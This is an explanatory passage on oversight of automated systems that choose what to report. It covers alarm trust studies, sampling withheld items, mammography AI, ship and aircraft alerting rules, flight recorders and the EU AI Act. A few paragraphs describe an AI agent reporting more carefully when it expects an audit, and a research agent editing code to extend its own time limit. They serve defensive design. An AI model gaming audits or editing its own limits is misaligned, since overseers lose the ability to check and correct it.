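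In practice, false alarms also make people doubt silence. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006) had 32 students follow a drifting target with a joystick while also pressing a key whenever a hard-to-read gauge left its permitted range. Each student completed 80 scored trials of 30 seconds, and the gauge went out of range in half of them. Three of the four groups had an automated aid, a computer voice that announced these failures. Two of the aids were right in only 60% of trials, and the researchers told the students which kind of mistake to expect.

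| Group | Failures announced | False alarms | Detection score (higher is better) | Average response time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | None | None | 3.03 | 0.82 s |
| Perfect aid | 40 of 40 | 0 | 3.20 | 0.42 s |
| Aid prone to false alarms | 40 of 40 | 32 | 2.04 | 1.91 s |
| Aid prone to misses | 8 of 40 | 0 | 2.61 | 0.88 s |

The aid prone to false alarms was worse than no aid. It never missed a failure, so the students could safely have ignored the gauge until the voice spoke, but their joystick tracking suggests they kept checking it. Before any alarm sounded, their average tracking error was 243, compared with 131 or less in the groups with a perfect aid or none. The group whose aid missed failures averaged 182, which was not significantly different from 243. Dixon and colleagues concluded that false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, while misses reduced only reliance.

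They also concluded that false alarms do more damage overall, but the experiment made misses unusually easy to handle. Failures were common, the students knew that their aid missed some, and the screen flashed red after every wrong answer. When the aid missed a failure, the students accepted its silence only 5% of the time. A refinery operator, by contrast, may go months without a serious fault, and nobody tells her when she misses one. As Dixon and colleagues point out, people can spot a false alarm immediately but may never notice a miss.

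Wiczorek and colleagues tested systems that made both kinds of mistake. Sixty students looked for the digit 3 in blurred images. Before each image, they saw a red cue for "threat" or a green one for "no threat". In two of the groups, the green cue was right 90% of the time, but the red cue was right 95% of the time in one group and 75% in the other. Students with the more accurate red cue relied on the green cue, while those with the less accurate red cue showed no sign of doing so. Varying the green cue's accuracy made no significant difference to how far students complied with the red one.

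People therefore seem to judge a system's silence partly by its alarms, which can mislead them. If an engineer raises the alarm threshold, the operator gets fewer false alarms and may trust the system's silence more, even though the system now leaves more faults unreported.

### Counting what nobody saw

An operator can count a system's false alarms by checking them, for example by walking to a pump reported as overheating and finding it cool, but she can't count misses this way because the system never shows them to her. If it shows her 500 items and withholds 99,500, she can work out how many of the 500 mattered, but she learns nothing directly about the rest. Some misses come to light when equipment fails, but often too late to help, and nobody may connect the failure with an item the system withheld months earlier. She also can't judge the withheld items by the ones she sees, because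 a system with correlated errors may show her no more mistakes than a much better one.

One remedy is to have the system keep every withheld item and to review a random sample of them. A separate program picks the sample, because the system might leave out errors it had not recognised. Reviewers then use other evidence, such as maintenance records or a second sensor, to decide whether the operator should have been told about each item. They also need to agree beforehand on what counts as a miss. A fault that the system corrected within four seconds may count as a miss on the oversight reading of what an operator needs to know, but not on the decision reading.

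Suppose the reviewers find no misses. If the true miss rate among withheld items is *p*, the chance that *n* random items include no miss is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean sample is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons, some of whom were claiming that their operations had no complications. A surgeon who has done 300 operations without a particular complication can be 95% confident only that the risk is no more than about 1%. "95% confident" means that if the risk were higher, at least 95% of series of 300 operations would include that complication.

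| Withheld items reviewed, with no miss found | Upper limit on the miss rate | Work at one minute per item |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 5 hours |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 500 hours |

To show that a system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 items, somebody has to review about 30,000 of them without finding a miss, which takes roughly three months of full-time work. Even a system with a true miss rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has about a 78% chance of failing this test because the sample includes at least one miss. One miss raises the upper limit on the miss rate to about 4.7/*n*, where *n* is the number of items reviewed, so the reviewers would have needed about 47,000 items to show the same thing.

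The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only half, a clean sample shows only that the rate is below about 6/*n*.

The limit on the miss rate should depend on how many items the system withholds and how much harm a miss can do. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a refinery's system that withholds a million items a year could have 100 misses. Those misses would be alarming if they were gas leaks, but hardly worth 500 hours of checking if they were late filter changes.

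### The Swedish mammography trial

European breast-screening programmes normally have two radiologists read every mammogram, because a second reader finds some cancers that the first misses. But most scans are normal, and many countries are short of radiologists. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether software could decide which scans needed a second reader.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with the software or to standard double reading. The software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the scans with the highest scores. Scans scoring 10, about 7% of the total, went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and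 specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a screening that did not detect them, either before the next screening or within two years.

| | With the software | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women included in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
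| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |

Radiologists did 44% fewer readings with the software and found 29% more cancers, with almost no increase in false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports the counts of interval cancers, the ones that screening missed. These misses can't be detected when they happen, so the researchers followed the women for two years to count them. The software group had 12% fewer, though this could be chance. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of 20% or more and narrowly did so, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

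The trial can't show how much the software's choice of the number of readers contributed, because the radiologists could also see its risk scores and marks. They had instructions to recall women whose scans were in the top 1% for risk unless the finding was obviously false. The marks may explain much of the rise in cancers found. The trial also used a single brand of software and mostly experienced radiologists at one centre. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion*, notes that the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer or the diagnosis of cancers that would never have caused harm.

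MASAI is good evidence for bounded discretion. The software ranked the scans and decided how much human attention each one got, but it couldn't withhold any of them. A radiologist read even the lowest-scoring scans and could call the women back for further tests. The programme used standard reading for the 342 scans the software failed to process.

An earlier analysis of the first 80,000 women, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, suggests what those readers added. In it, 30,464 women had scores from 1 to 7. Showing a miss rate below 1 in 10,000 would take about that many reviews, all of them clean, but screening found six cancers among these women, or about one in 5,000. If the software had cleared their scans without a reader, it could have missed all six. Some of the six women may have been recalled because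 they reported a lump, and the radiologists may have overlooked other cancers, so six is only a rough guide.

A health service might reasonably decide that reading 5,000 scans to find one cancer is a poor use of its radiologists' time. Elías-Cabot, Romero-Martín and colleagues (2026) tested a way to reduce that reading in a study of 31,301 women in Spain. The software declared low-risk scans normal without a radiologist, and two radiologists read the rest with its help. The researchers ran standard double reading in parallel, so radiologists also read the scans the software had cleared. AuntMinnie's *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload* reports that the strategy excluded about two-thirds of scans from reading and found 15% more cancers, but also recalled nearly 15% more women.

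The Spanish result supports giving software wider discretion in one well-studied task. Human readers miss abnormalities too. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review of software that clears chest X-rays by itself, found that the software detected 97.8% of abnormal images on average. The review gives a range of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, but the two sets of figures come from different studies and aren't directly comparable. In the Spanish trial, standard reading let the researchers check every scan the software would have withheld. A programme that drops the human reader loses that check unless it keeps reviewing a sample of the withheld scans.

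### What breaks the guarantee

A clean sample is evidence only about the system and conditions that produced it. If a refinery takes its 30,000 items from a quiet summer, they will reveal little about a winter start-up. They may not even reveal much about the summer if most come from one pump, because the rule of three assumes that the items are independent. Sánchez describes a model for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that was already in clinical use when researchers tested it independently. Given one patient with sepsis and one without, it ranked the patient with sepsis higher only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

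An update can also make earlier results out of date. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version of the software used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the highest score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given that score hardly changed, at 44.5% compared with 45.0%. The update therefore made the software better at recognising cancers that radiologists were already finding, but not the ones they had missed.

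A company doesn't have to start testing from scratch after every update if it has kept its old samples. Lång and colleagues planned to store the trial's mammograms so that they could run newer software on them and compare the results with the known diagnoses. This would test the new scores, but not how radiologists respond to them. They also wanted programmes that adopt such software to monitor its performance continuously.

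The people who check the system can also become less reliable. Lång and colleagues warn that good results could lead radiologists to rely on the software too much over time. Sánchez cites a study of doctors who examined patients' bowels for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. After AI assistance had become routine, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused the fall. But if reviewers lose skill in the same way, they will find fewer of the system's misses in each sample, and the system will seem to be improving even if it isn't.

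Sampling also fails if a system can tell which items people will review. A pump controller can't do this, but an AI agent might, for example by reading the audit schedule, and training could reward it for reporting more fully on those items. A clean sample would then show only how the agent reports when it expects a review. The company can make this harder by choosing the sample only after the agent has decided what to report, from a log that the agent can't edit. It should also not announce its sampling periods, since the agent could be more careful during them.

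Rare events are harder to test for. Suppose one in every 100,000 withheld items is a warning of a gas leak. A random sample of 30,000 has only about a 26% chance of including one. The system could withhold every such warning and still pass the test, because its overall miss rate would be below 1 in 10,000. Reviewing about 300,000 items would give a 95% chance of finding one, but at a minute per item, this would take one person more than two years of full-time work. Engineers can simulate leaks instead and see whether the system reports them, but this tests only the kinds of leak they have thought of.

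## Reports a system must always make

Random sampling is a poor test for warnings as rare as those of gas leaks, so a company can instead put gas leaks on a fixed list of events that the system must always report. The list sets a threshold for each event, so the person or machine on watch doesn't decide whether to report it. Ships and hospitals used such lists long before anyone wrote them for software.

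### Standing orders on the Fitzgerald

A ship's captain has to sleep, so he leaves *standing orders*, which include rules for when the officer on watch must call him. On the USS Fitzgerald, a US Navy destroyer, the officer had to call about any vessel that was going to pass within three nautical miles, whether or not the officer thought there was any danger. The call was due when the vessel was five miles away or 20 minutes before its closest approach, whichever came first.

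At about 01:30 on 17 June 2017, the destroyer Fitzgerald collided with the container ship ACX Crystal off Japan, killing seven of the destroyer's crew. The NTSB's *Collision between US Navy Destroyer Fitzgerald and Philippine-Flag Container Ship ACX Crystal* (2020) reports that the officer last called the captain at 00:33, although several later vessels also came within three miles. When the container ship was about four miles away, the radar system predicted that it would pass 0.75 miles from the destroyer. By then the call was overdue, and with the ships closing at more than 30 knots, less than eight minutes remained. The Diplomat (2017), summarising the Navy's own report, adds that the officer also hadn't reported three other ships that the destroyer had earlier crossed ahead of at less than three miles, one of them at 650 yards.

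In orders quoted by Defense News, the captain also told the officer to call him when in doubt. That instruction was little help because the officer believed until about a minute before the collision that the destroyer would pass clear. The three-mile rule still applied because it depended on distance rather than the officer's confidence.

The ACX Crystal's officer had similar orders. He was to stay at least a mile from other ships and call the master if he couldn't or if he was in doubt. He did have doubts about the destroyer and flashed a light at it, but the NTSB's narrative of those minutes includes no call to the master. He first signalled only about three minutes before the collision, so a call would probably have come too late anyway. Doubt often arises after a fixed threshold would already have prompted a call.

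The NTSB blamed the destroyer's failures on fatigue, weak training and poor communication, among other things. Heavy traffic may also have made the three-mile rule seem unreasonable. One sailor said he had seen 80 to 100 vessels during his watch, and an officer who obeyed it might have had to wake the captain repeatedly. The captain had relaxed another of his orders that evening, doubling the distance the ship could stray from its planned track before the officer had to call him, partly so that he could "get a little more sleep before the next day".

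He had the authority to do that, but his need for sleep was a poor basis for a threshold. The NTSB thought he should have put a more experienced officer on the bridge. If a sensible rule would produce constant calls, the situation probably needs more human attention, and relaxing the rule hides that need.

Software could have called the captain's cabin whenever it predicted a pass within three miles, even if the officer hesitated to wake him. But the Fitzgerald's radar system calculated closest approaches only for ships it had locked onto, and the officer had trouble getting it to lock on. A rule that a system must always report an event works only if the system detects the event.

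### Critical values in hospital laboratories

Hospital laboratories have kept lists of *critical values* since the 1970s. These are test results so abnormal that the patient may die without prompt treatment, such as a blood potassium level well above 6 millimoles per litre, which can stop the heart. Hospitals set their own thresholds, but in the United States, federal rules require the laboratory to immediately alert whoever ordered the test when a result crosses one.

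The technician does not decide whether the result matters, because she usually doesn't know enough about the patient. A high potassium level may be an emergency for one person and expected in another who is about to have dialysis. She does have to judge whether the result is accurate. Damaged blood cells leak potassium into the sample, so a high reading may not reflect the patient's actual level. Most automated systems need the same division of work. The system may check whether a measurement is sound, but it should not decide whether a sound measurement over the threshold is important.

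The person who takes the call normally reads the result back, which catches mishearings, and the laboratory records who took the call and when. The hospital can then count late and missing calls every month and find out before a patient dies if staff are neglecting the list.

### The rule for cockpit alerts

In the United States, regulation 14 CFR 25.1322 governs alerts to the crews of large aircraft. The original version took effect in 1977 and prescribed coloured lights. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, rewrote it with effect from 2011, after displays, sounds and vibrating controls had replaced many of those lights. The current text, in the FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), sets three grades of alert.

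| Grade | When the crew must notice | When the crew must respond | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red |
| Caution | Immediately | Later | Amber or yellow |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Later, if at all | Any except red or green |

Warnings and cautions must reach the crew through at least two senses, for example with a light and a sound. Every alert must help the crew identify the problem and work out what to do, remain understandable when several go off together, and stop once the problem is gone.

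The regulation leaves manufacturers to list the faults that need an alert on each aircraft, and the FAA reviews the list before it certifies the design. The FAA's *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), which is guidance rather than law, recommends alerts only for conditions the crew must know about to decide and respond. The crew may not need an alert if one of several sensors fails, but should get one if a system's only sensor fails.

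The regulation also treats unnecessary alerts as a hazard, and designers must prevent them. If the alerting system breaks and keeps sounding, the crew must have a way to silence it. The control must be placed where they won't use it by accident or out of habit, and the cockpit must show unmistakably that the alert is off. Under the guidance, pilots should be able to recall a cleared message for as long as the fault persists, and manufacturers should provide tests or analyses showing that delayed and inhibited alerts don't reduce safety.

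### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows what can happen when a manufacturer leaves a report off the list, or lists it but fails to make it work. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017. According to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020), Lion Air flight 610 crashed in October 2018, 13 minutes after take-off, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed in March 2019, six minutes into its flight. The two crashes killed 346 people.

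The MAX had heavier engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which could push the nose too high in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down. On both flights, according to WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures*, a single sensor gave a false angle-of-attack reading, and MCAS repeatedly forced the nose down until the pilots could no longer recover.

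Pilots could not look up MCAS in their manual. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove the references to MCAS, and the FAA agreed, according to *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, Fierce Electronics' summary of a congressional investigation. AirInsight quotes the investigators' finding that Boeing asked just hours after getting approval for a redesign of MCAS. The redesign extended the software to low speeds.

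Boeing had a financial reason to play MCAS down. Its contract with Southwest Airlines, the first US customer, obliged it to cut the price if pilots needed simulator training for the new model. An internal Boeing email warned that presenting MCAS as a new function might have a "greater certification and training impact". Boeing gained from the omission, and courts are wary of letting managers choose what shareholders hear because managers can gain in the same way.

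Boeing also withheld the result of a simulator test in which one of its own pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to an unwanted MCAS activation. Federal guidelines assumed four seconds. Business Jet Traveler reports that Boeing had no duty to share the result with the FAA or its customers, and that the investigators thought the case was a strong reason to create one.

The second omission was an alert called AOA Disagree, which displays a message if the readings from the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors differ. It was supposed to be standard on every MAX. By mistake, the software made it work only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack display, so it didn't work on about 80% of the fleet. Boeing discovered this in 2017, decided it didn't affect safety, and planned to correct it in a later update.

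It's uncertain whether the alert would have saved either flight. The crews already faced several alarms at once, and the Lion Air pilots would not have learned from a message about sensors that software they had never heard of was moving the nose. But the alert could have helped mechanics find the fault before the Lion Air flight. The aircraft had flown with the bad sensor the day before, and Indonesian investigators found that the missing alert had deprived the mechanics of a clue. Better documentation wasn't a complete remedy either, because Boeing had told airlines about MCAS before the Ethiopian crash.

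MCAS had no discretion over what it reported. People decided what the manual would contain and made the error that disabled the alert. A fixed list of reports therefore protects the operator only if someone other than the supplier checks what is on it and confirms that each report works on the equipment she has.

### What Congress required, and what it changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of 2020 barred the FAA from certifying large aircraft after 27 December 2022 unless their alerting systems distinguish warnings, cautions and advisories and help the crew decide which problem to deal with first. Boeing had not yet obtained certification for the 737 MAX 7 and MAX 10, which used the 737's older style of alerting.

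Congress amended the law at the end of 2022. The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Title 49—Transportation*, exempts any aircraft whose maker applied for certification before 27 December 2020, and this exemption covers both versions. In exchange, the law requires two changes to the whole MAX family. The FAA's *Implementation of Required Safety Enhancements on Boeing 737 MAX Airplanes* (2025) describes one as a "synthetic enhanced angle of attack system", which provides an additional estimate of the angle, and the other as a means of shutting off stall and overspeed warnings.

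The FAA certified the MAX 7 on 3 August 2026 and required updates to the flight-control software and the alerting system (CAPA, *Boeing receives FAA certification for 737 MAX 7*, 2026). When it certified the MAX 10 on 20 October, it set the deadlines for the rest of the family. From October 2027, every newly built MAX must have both changes before it can receive an airworthiness certificate, and airlines must update their existing aircraft by October 2029 (Ryan, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, 2026).

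The compromise addresses the failure that caused the crashes, but it doesn't give MAX pilots the help with priorities that Congress first demanded. One argument for it is that pilots who switch between versions of the 737 could make mistakes if one version had a very different alerting system. The shut-off would have helped the Lion Air crew, who had a false stall warning for most of the flight, but the crew of Air France 447 might have used it to silence a true one. That risk makes the regulation's requirement for a control that pilots can't use out of habit important.

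### Justifying each alarm in a plant

Refineries and chemical plants have thousands of possible alarms, and under the ISA and IEC standards they should justify each one. In a process called *rationalisation*, engineers and operators meet to record what causes the alarm, what happens if nobody responds, what the operator should do and how long the operator has to do it. If the team can't name a response, the item should not be an alarm.

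The answers also help set the threshold. Suppose a pump bearing fails at 110°C and, once something goes wrong, heats up by one degree a minute. If the operator needs 15 minutes to start another pump and stop this one, the alarm has to sound at 95°C or below. An alarm at 105°C would still be accurate, but it would leave her only five minutes.

The team enters its decisions in a master alarm database. Anyone changing a threshold or a priority must give a reason and get approval, and software can compare the control system's live settings with the database to find unapproved changes. The same procedure applies to logic that suppresses alarms automatically. Taking an alarm out of service also needs authorisation, though operators can usually shelve minor alarms themselves. Under these rules, a tired supervisor who wanted to double a threshold for the night would need someone else to review the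 change.

A learned model that ranks alarms is hard to fit into this procedure, because each time it keeps an alarm off the screen, it in effect makes a small unapproved change. One workable arrangement is to mark certain alarms in the database as ones the model cannot affect, approve the classes it may rank, and require approval for every new version of the model.

This test depends on what the operator would do, so it follows the decision reading and rules out alarms for faults that the system has already corrected. Plants therefore also need mandatory reports that aren't alarms, such as a regular count of those faults.

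### Events that nobody listed

A list of required reports covers only the situations its writers thought of. A duty to report when in doubt can fill some of the gaps, but it fails when the officer is confident and wrong, as happened on the Fitzgerald. Software has the same weakness if it assigns low confidence to only a few of its errors.

Engineers can make the duty to report depend less on the system's doubts by listing what it may leave unreported and requiring it to report everything else. Suppose an AI agent takes 2,000 actions in a week, and 1,960 belong to classes its user has approved as routine, such as reading files in the project folder. The agent must report the other 40 even if it considers them trivial, and nobody has to foresee what they will be.

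This works only for things that differ visibly from routine. The agent that used one fruit fly to represent a whole group probably ran commands that looked much like those of a correct analysis. To catch that, the laboratory would have had to require a report of any departure from its usual method and have something other than the agent compare the agent's work with that method.

The other problem is that a long list produces too many needless reports. Suppose each event on a list triggers a needless report twice a year. A list of 100 events then produces about four needless reports a week, and a list of 2,000 produces about 11 a day. Lists also tend to grow, because engineers risk blame for the next accident if they remove an item but not if they add one.

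Grading reports by urgency reduces interruptions, since only warnings and cautions demand immediate attention, but it leaves just as much to read, so people also have to prune the list regularly. Frequency alone is a bad guide to what to remove. A fire alarm that has never sounded may be the most valuable item on the list, whereas an alarm that sounds every day and never leads to action is a good candidate for removal or a lower grade. The system can supply the figures and suggest changes, but a person should approve them, because a system that removes items from its own list is again deciding what to report.

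### An example list

The following list is for a refinery control system that runs pumps and valves by itself. The thresholds are examples, and engineers would have to set them for each plant.

| Event | Threshold | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The reporting channel fails | No heartbeat signal for 30 seconds | Warning at once, from a separate device |
| Compensation approaches its limit | More than half the available range for 10 seconds | Caution within 5 seconds |
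| Sensors disagree | Two readings of the same quantity differ by 5% for 10 seconds | Caution within 5 seconds |
| A reserve runs out | No standby pump available | Caution within 5 seconds |
| The system is about to vent gas | Any amount | Caution 2 minutes before, or at once in an emergency |
| The system changes its mode or its own limits | Any change | Advisory within 1 minute |
| The system keeps correcting its own mistakes | Third correction in 30 days | Advisory by the end of the shift |
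| The system does something unlisted | Any action outside the approved routine | Advisory by the end of the shift |

The rows on failures and modes follow long-standing advice. The FAA's *Automation*, a chapter of a 2003 design standard, says automation should keep its user informed of its operating mode and of any failure or degradation. The chapter calls automation with poor feedback "silent".

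With this list, a system that mistook a leak for sensor drift would still have to tell the operator that a second gauge disagreed with the first. It could add that drift was the suspected cause. The list would not help if both gauges gave the same misleading reading.

The sensor row is also the most likely to overload operators, because a single worn gauge could trigger a report dozens of times a month. Replacing the gauge would stop these reports. Raising the threshold to 10% would too, but it would also hide real disagreements across the plant.

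The last two rows are the easiest for the system to get wrong, since it may not detect its own mistakes or may class an unusual action as routine. A separate program should therefore count the corrections and compare the actions with the approved list, using records that the control system can't alter.

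## Records and channels the system does not control

A company can let a system choose what appears on the operator's screen without letting it control the record of what happened, the operator's other sources of information, or the reporting policy. If the system leaves out something important, another instrument may still reveal it in time, and if none does, someone can find the omission later by checking the record.

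### What flight recorders keep

Airliners carry one recorder for cockpit sound and another for flight data, such as speeds, altitudes and control positions. The data recorder keeps at least the last 25 hours. Engineers and regulators, not the autopilot, decide in advance which values the data recorder stores. Pilots can usually cut a recorder's power with a circuit breaker, but they can't edit what it has stored.

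The flight recorders from Air France 447 lay on the Atlantic seabed for nearly two years before a search team recovered them. They had stored the angle of attack, which the pilots could not see directly, and the readings helped investigators work out why the stall warning had stopped and started.

The data recorder had not stored the airspeed shown on the right-hand display, in front of the co-pilot who was flying. The BEA recommended recording the values on that side and fitting cameras to film the instrument panel. Such records matter even more for a system that can decide what to report, because a reviewer who knows what the system registered, but not what it displayed, can't tell whether it withheld an item or the operator overlooked it.

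Recorders also overwrite old recordings. When a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 in January 2024, the cockpit voice recorder kept running after the landing and recorded over the event, because it held only two hours of sound. Congress ordered a move to 25-hour voice recorders later that year.

Access to the two recorders differs. US law bars the NTSB from releasing cockpit audio to the public, although it can publish transcripts. Many airlines routinely analyse data from ordinary flights to find problems such as unstable approaches, often under agreements that protect individual pilots.

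### What an automated car must record

An automated lane keeping system drives a car on motorway-type roads and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) requires every car with such a system to carry a device that records how the system and the driver interacted.

| Question | Rule |
|---|---|
| What does it record? | Switching on and off, requests to take over, emergency manoeuvres, detected collisions, severe failures and some lane changes |
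| What does each entry show? | The event, any listed reason for it, the date, the time to within a second and the software version |
| When does it delete entries? | When the memory is full, starting with the oldest |
| Can people read it after a crash? | Yes, through a standard port, even without the car's main power |
| What protects it? | A design that guards against erasure and other manipulation |
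| Who may read it? | National or regional law decides |

The recorder must also be able to signal to the driving system that it is working, which serves the same purpose as a heartbeat signal.

The driving system can't leave a request to take over out of the log, even if it classifies the request as unimportant. But some entries depend on what the system detects, so it can't log a collision it doesn't detect. The regulation partly covers this gap by also requiring an entry when the car's event data recorder, which stores crash data, is triggered.

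The required entries don't include hazards that the system detected but dismissed. If it mistakes a stationary lorry for a bridge and the driver brakes in time, the recorder logs the driver's override but need not log the mistake. An investigator could at least use the time of the override as a starting point.

According to a note in the regulation, a UN working party was considering a capacity of 2,500 entries to cover six months of use, which works out to about 14 a day. A car that produced 100 a day would start to overwrite entries after 25 days, so a complaint made a month after an incident could come too late.

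The experts who developed the requirement said its main purpose was to monitor safety and identify when the system was in control, according to a meeting report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. Other people may also use the data to decide who was liable for a crash. To protect privacy, national law can require that data retrieved with the crash data show only how long before the crash each event happened, not the date and time.

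Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers will have to monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road, and the vehicles must record safety data that is available for oversight (UN News, 2026). In May, experts were still planning guidance on access to the data and on what "readily accessible" means, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026).

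The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, has concentrated on reports from companies. Its 2021 order, amended in 2025, told companies to report certain crashes if an automated driving system had been in use within the 30 seconds before impact, even if they blamed another driver. This gives the regulator information without having to retrieve it from a car, but only about crashes. The UN recorder also stores requests for the driver to take over on uneventful journeys.

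### Another view of the same plant

To notice what the system has withheld in time to act, the operator needs a source of information that the system doesn't filter, such as a gauge wired straight to a pipe, a camera or a colleague with a radio. That source also has to fail for different reasons than the system's own sensors do. Air France 447 had three airspeed measurements from separate probes, but ice could block all the probes at once.

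Suppose a control system fails to report one leak in 100 and a separate gauge fails to show one in 20. If the failures are independent, both miss one leak in 2,000. But if a fifth of the system's misses have a cause that also disables the gauge, such as a blocked pipe that feeds both sensors, the chance that both miss a leak is

$$0.01 \times (0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 0.05) = 0.0024$$

or about one in 417. The gauge is still well worth having, but a second gauge on the same pipe would add little.

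The operator also has to be willing to believe the other source. Before the 2003 blackout, FirstEnergy's operator dismissed a phone call that correctly reported a line trip. A company can prevent this by requiring staff to check any outside report against a measurement that doesn't pass through the alarm software.

An independent check on an AI agent's work can be very simple. In the fruit-fly laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, an agent had to label when a fly's leg was on the ground and when it was swinging forward. The lead researcher checked a plot of the left and right front legs, which should alternate when a fly walks. If they don't, something has gone wrong before the labelling begins. He can read the plot in seconds, without the agent's account of its work. But the plot is independent only if the laboratory draws it from the original tracking data, because an agent that has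 misread the data could plot the same mistake.

Some errors don't show up in the plot. Some programming languages count from zero and others from one, so an agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one video frame. The legs still alternate, and the plot looks normal.

### Who may change the reporting policy

A system that can edit its own reporting policy can remove any limit the policy contains. Passi and Singh recount that when experiments run by The AI Scientist, a research agent from Sakana AI, took too long, the agent tried to edit the code to extend the time limit instead of making the experiments faster. An agent with access to its reporting settings could try to get around a required report in the same way.

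Requiring a person to approve every change is therefore not enough. The system should also be technically unable to make a change alone, and the approver should have little to gain from problems going unreported. A shift supervisor whose bonus depends on a low alarm count is a poor choice, as is a supplier who wants the product to look reliable.

The rule in Regulation 157 about software versions is useful here too. If an operator discovers in June that the system withheld a warning in March, the investigator needs to know which policy was in force then. An update to a learned model can change its reporting policy, so the company should record the model version with every report.

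### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets similar duties for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as sorting job applications, and AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products, such as lifts. The Act distinguishes *providers*, who develop a system or have it developed and put it on the market, from *deployers*, the organisations that use it.

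High-risk systems must be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime, according to the European Commission's *Article 12* page. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and major modifications, and to monitoring by the provider after sale and by the deployer during use. The article doesn't require the system to record everything it registers, or what it showed its overseer. It also doesn't prohibit the system from altering its own log, whereas Regulation 157 requires protection against manipulation.

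Article 12 sets a minimum list of what logs must contain only for remote biometric identification, which includes matching faces from cameras against a database. The log must record when the system was in use, which database it searched, who verified the results and the input data that led to a match. It need not record input data that produced no match, so if the system fails to recognise a wanted person, the log may contain no trace of the missed face. This omission is reasonable, because a log of every unmatched face would be a record of innocent people's movements, but it also means that investigators may be unable to count the system's misses.

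Under Article 14, providers must enable human overseers to understand the system's abilities and limits, monitor it for anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Overseers must also be able to stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

None of this directly addresses a system that selects what its overseer sees. An overseer could have a stop button and a clear explanation of every alert, and still have no way to find the alerts the system withheld. The best argument that the Act covers this case rests on the duty to let people "duly monitor" the system and detect anomalies, which they can hardly do if the system hides them. A provider could reply that the duty applies only "as appropriate and proportionate", and that its filter keeps overseers from being overwhelmed. The Act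 requires the Commission to publish guidelines on these articles, which could settle the question.

For biometric identification, two qualified people must normally confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. This rule protects people from false matches, but it doesn't require a second person to check the faces the system passed over. In the terms Meyer uses for alarms, it guards against misplaced compliance but not misplaced reliance.

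In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) argue more broadly that the Act assumes without evidence that human oversight works, and does not clearly define the oversight it requires, leaving that to standards bodies.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' own duties. They must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.

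Logs kept for only six months may be gone before anyone discovers a miss. In the Swedish mammography trial, researchers followed women for two years to count the cancers that screening had missed. A clinic that deleted its logs after six months could not have looked up what the software registered in many of those cases. The phrase "appropriate to the intended purpose" probably requires a longer period for mammography screening, but each deployer has to determine that for itself.

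The duty also covers only logs the deployer controls. The provider has a matching duty for the logs it controls, quoted in activeMind.legal's *Article 19*. If the system runs on the provider's computers, the provider may hold the whole record, and Article 26 doesn't itself entitle the deployer to see it.

### When the duties begin

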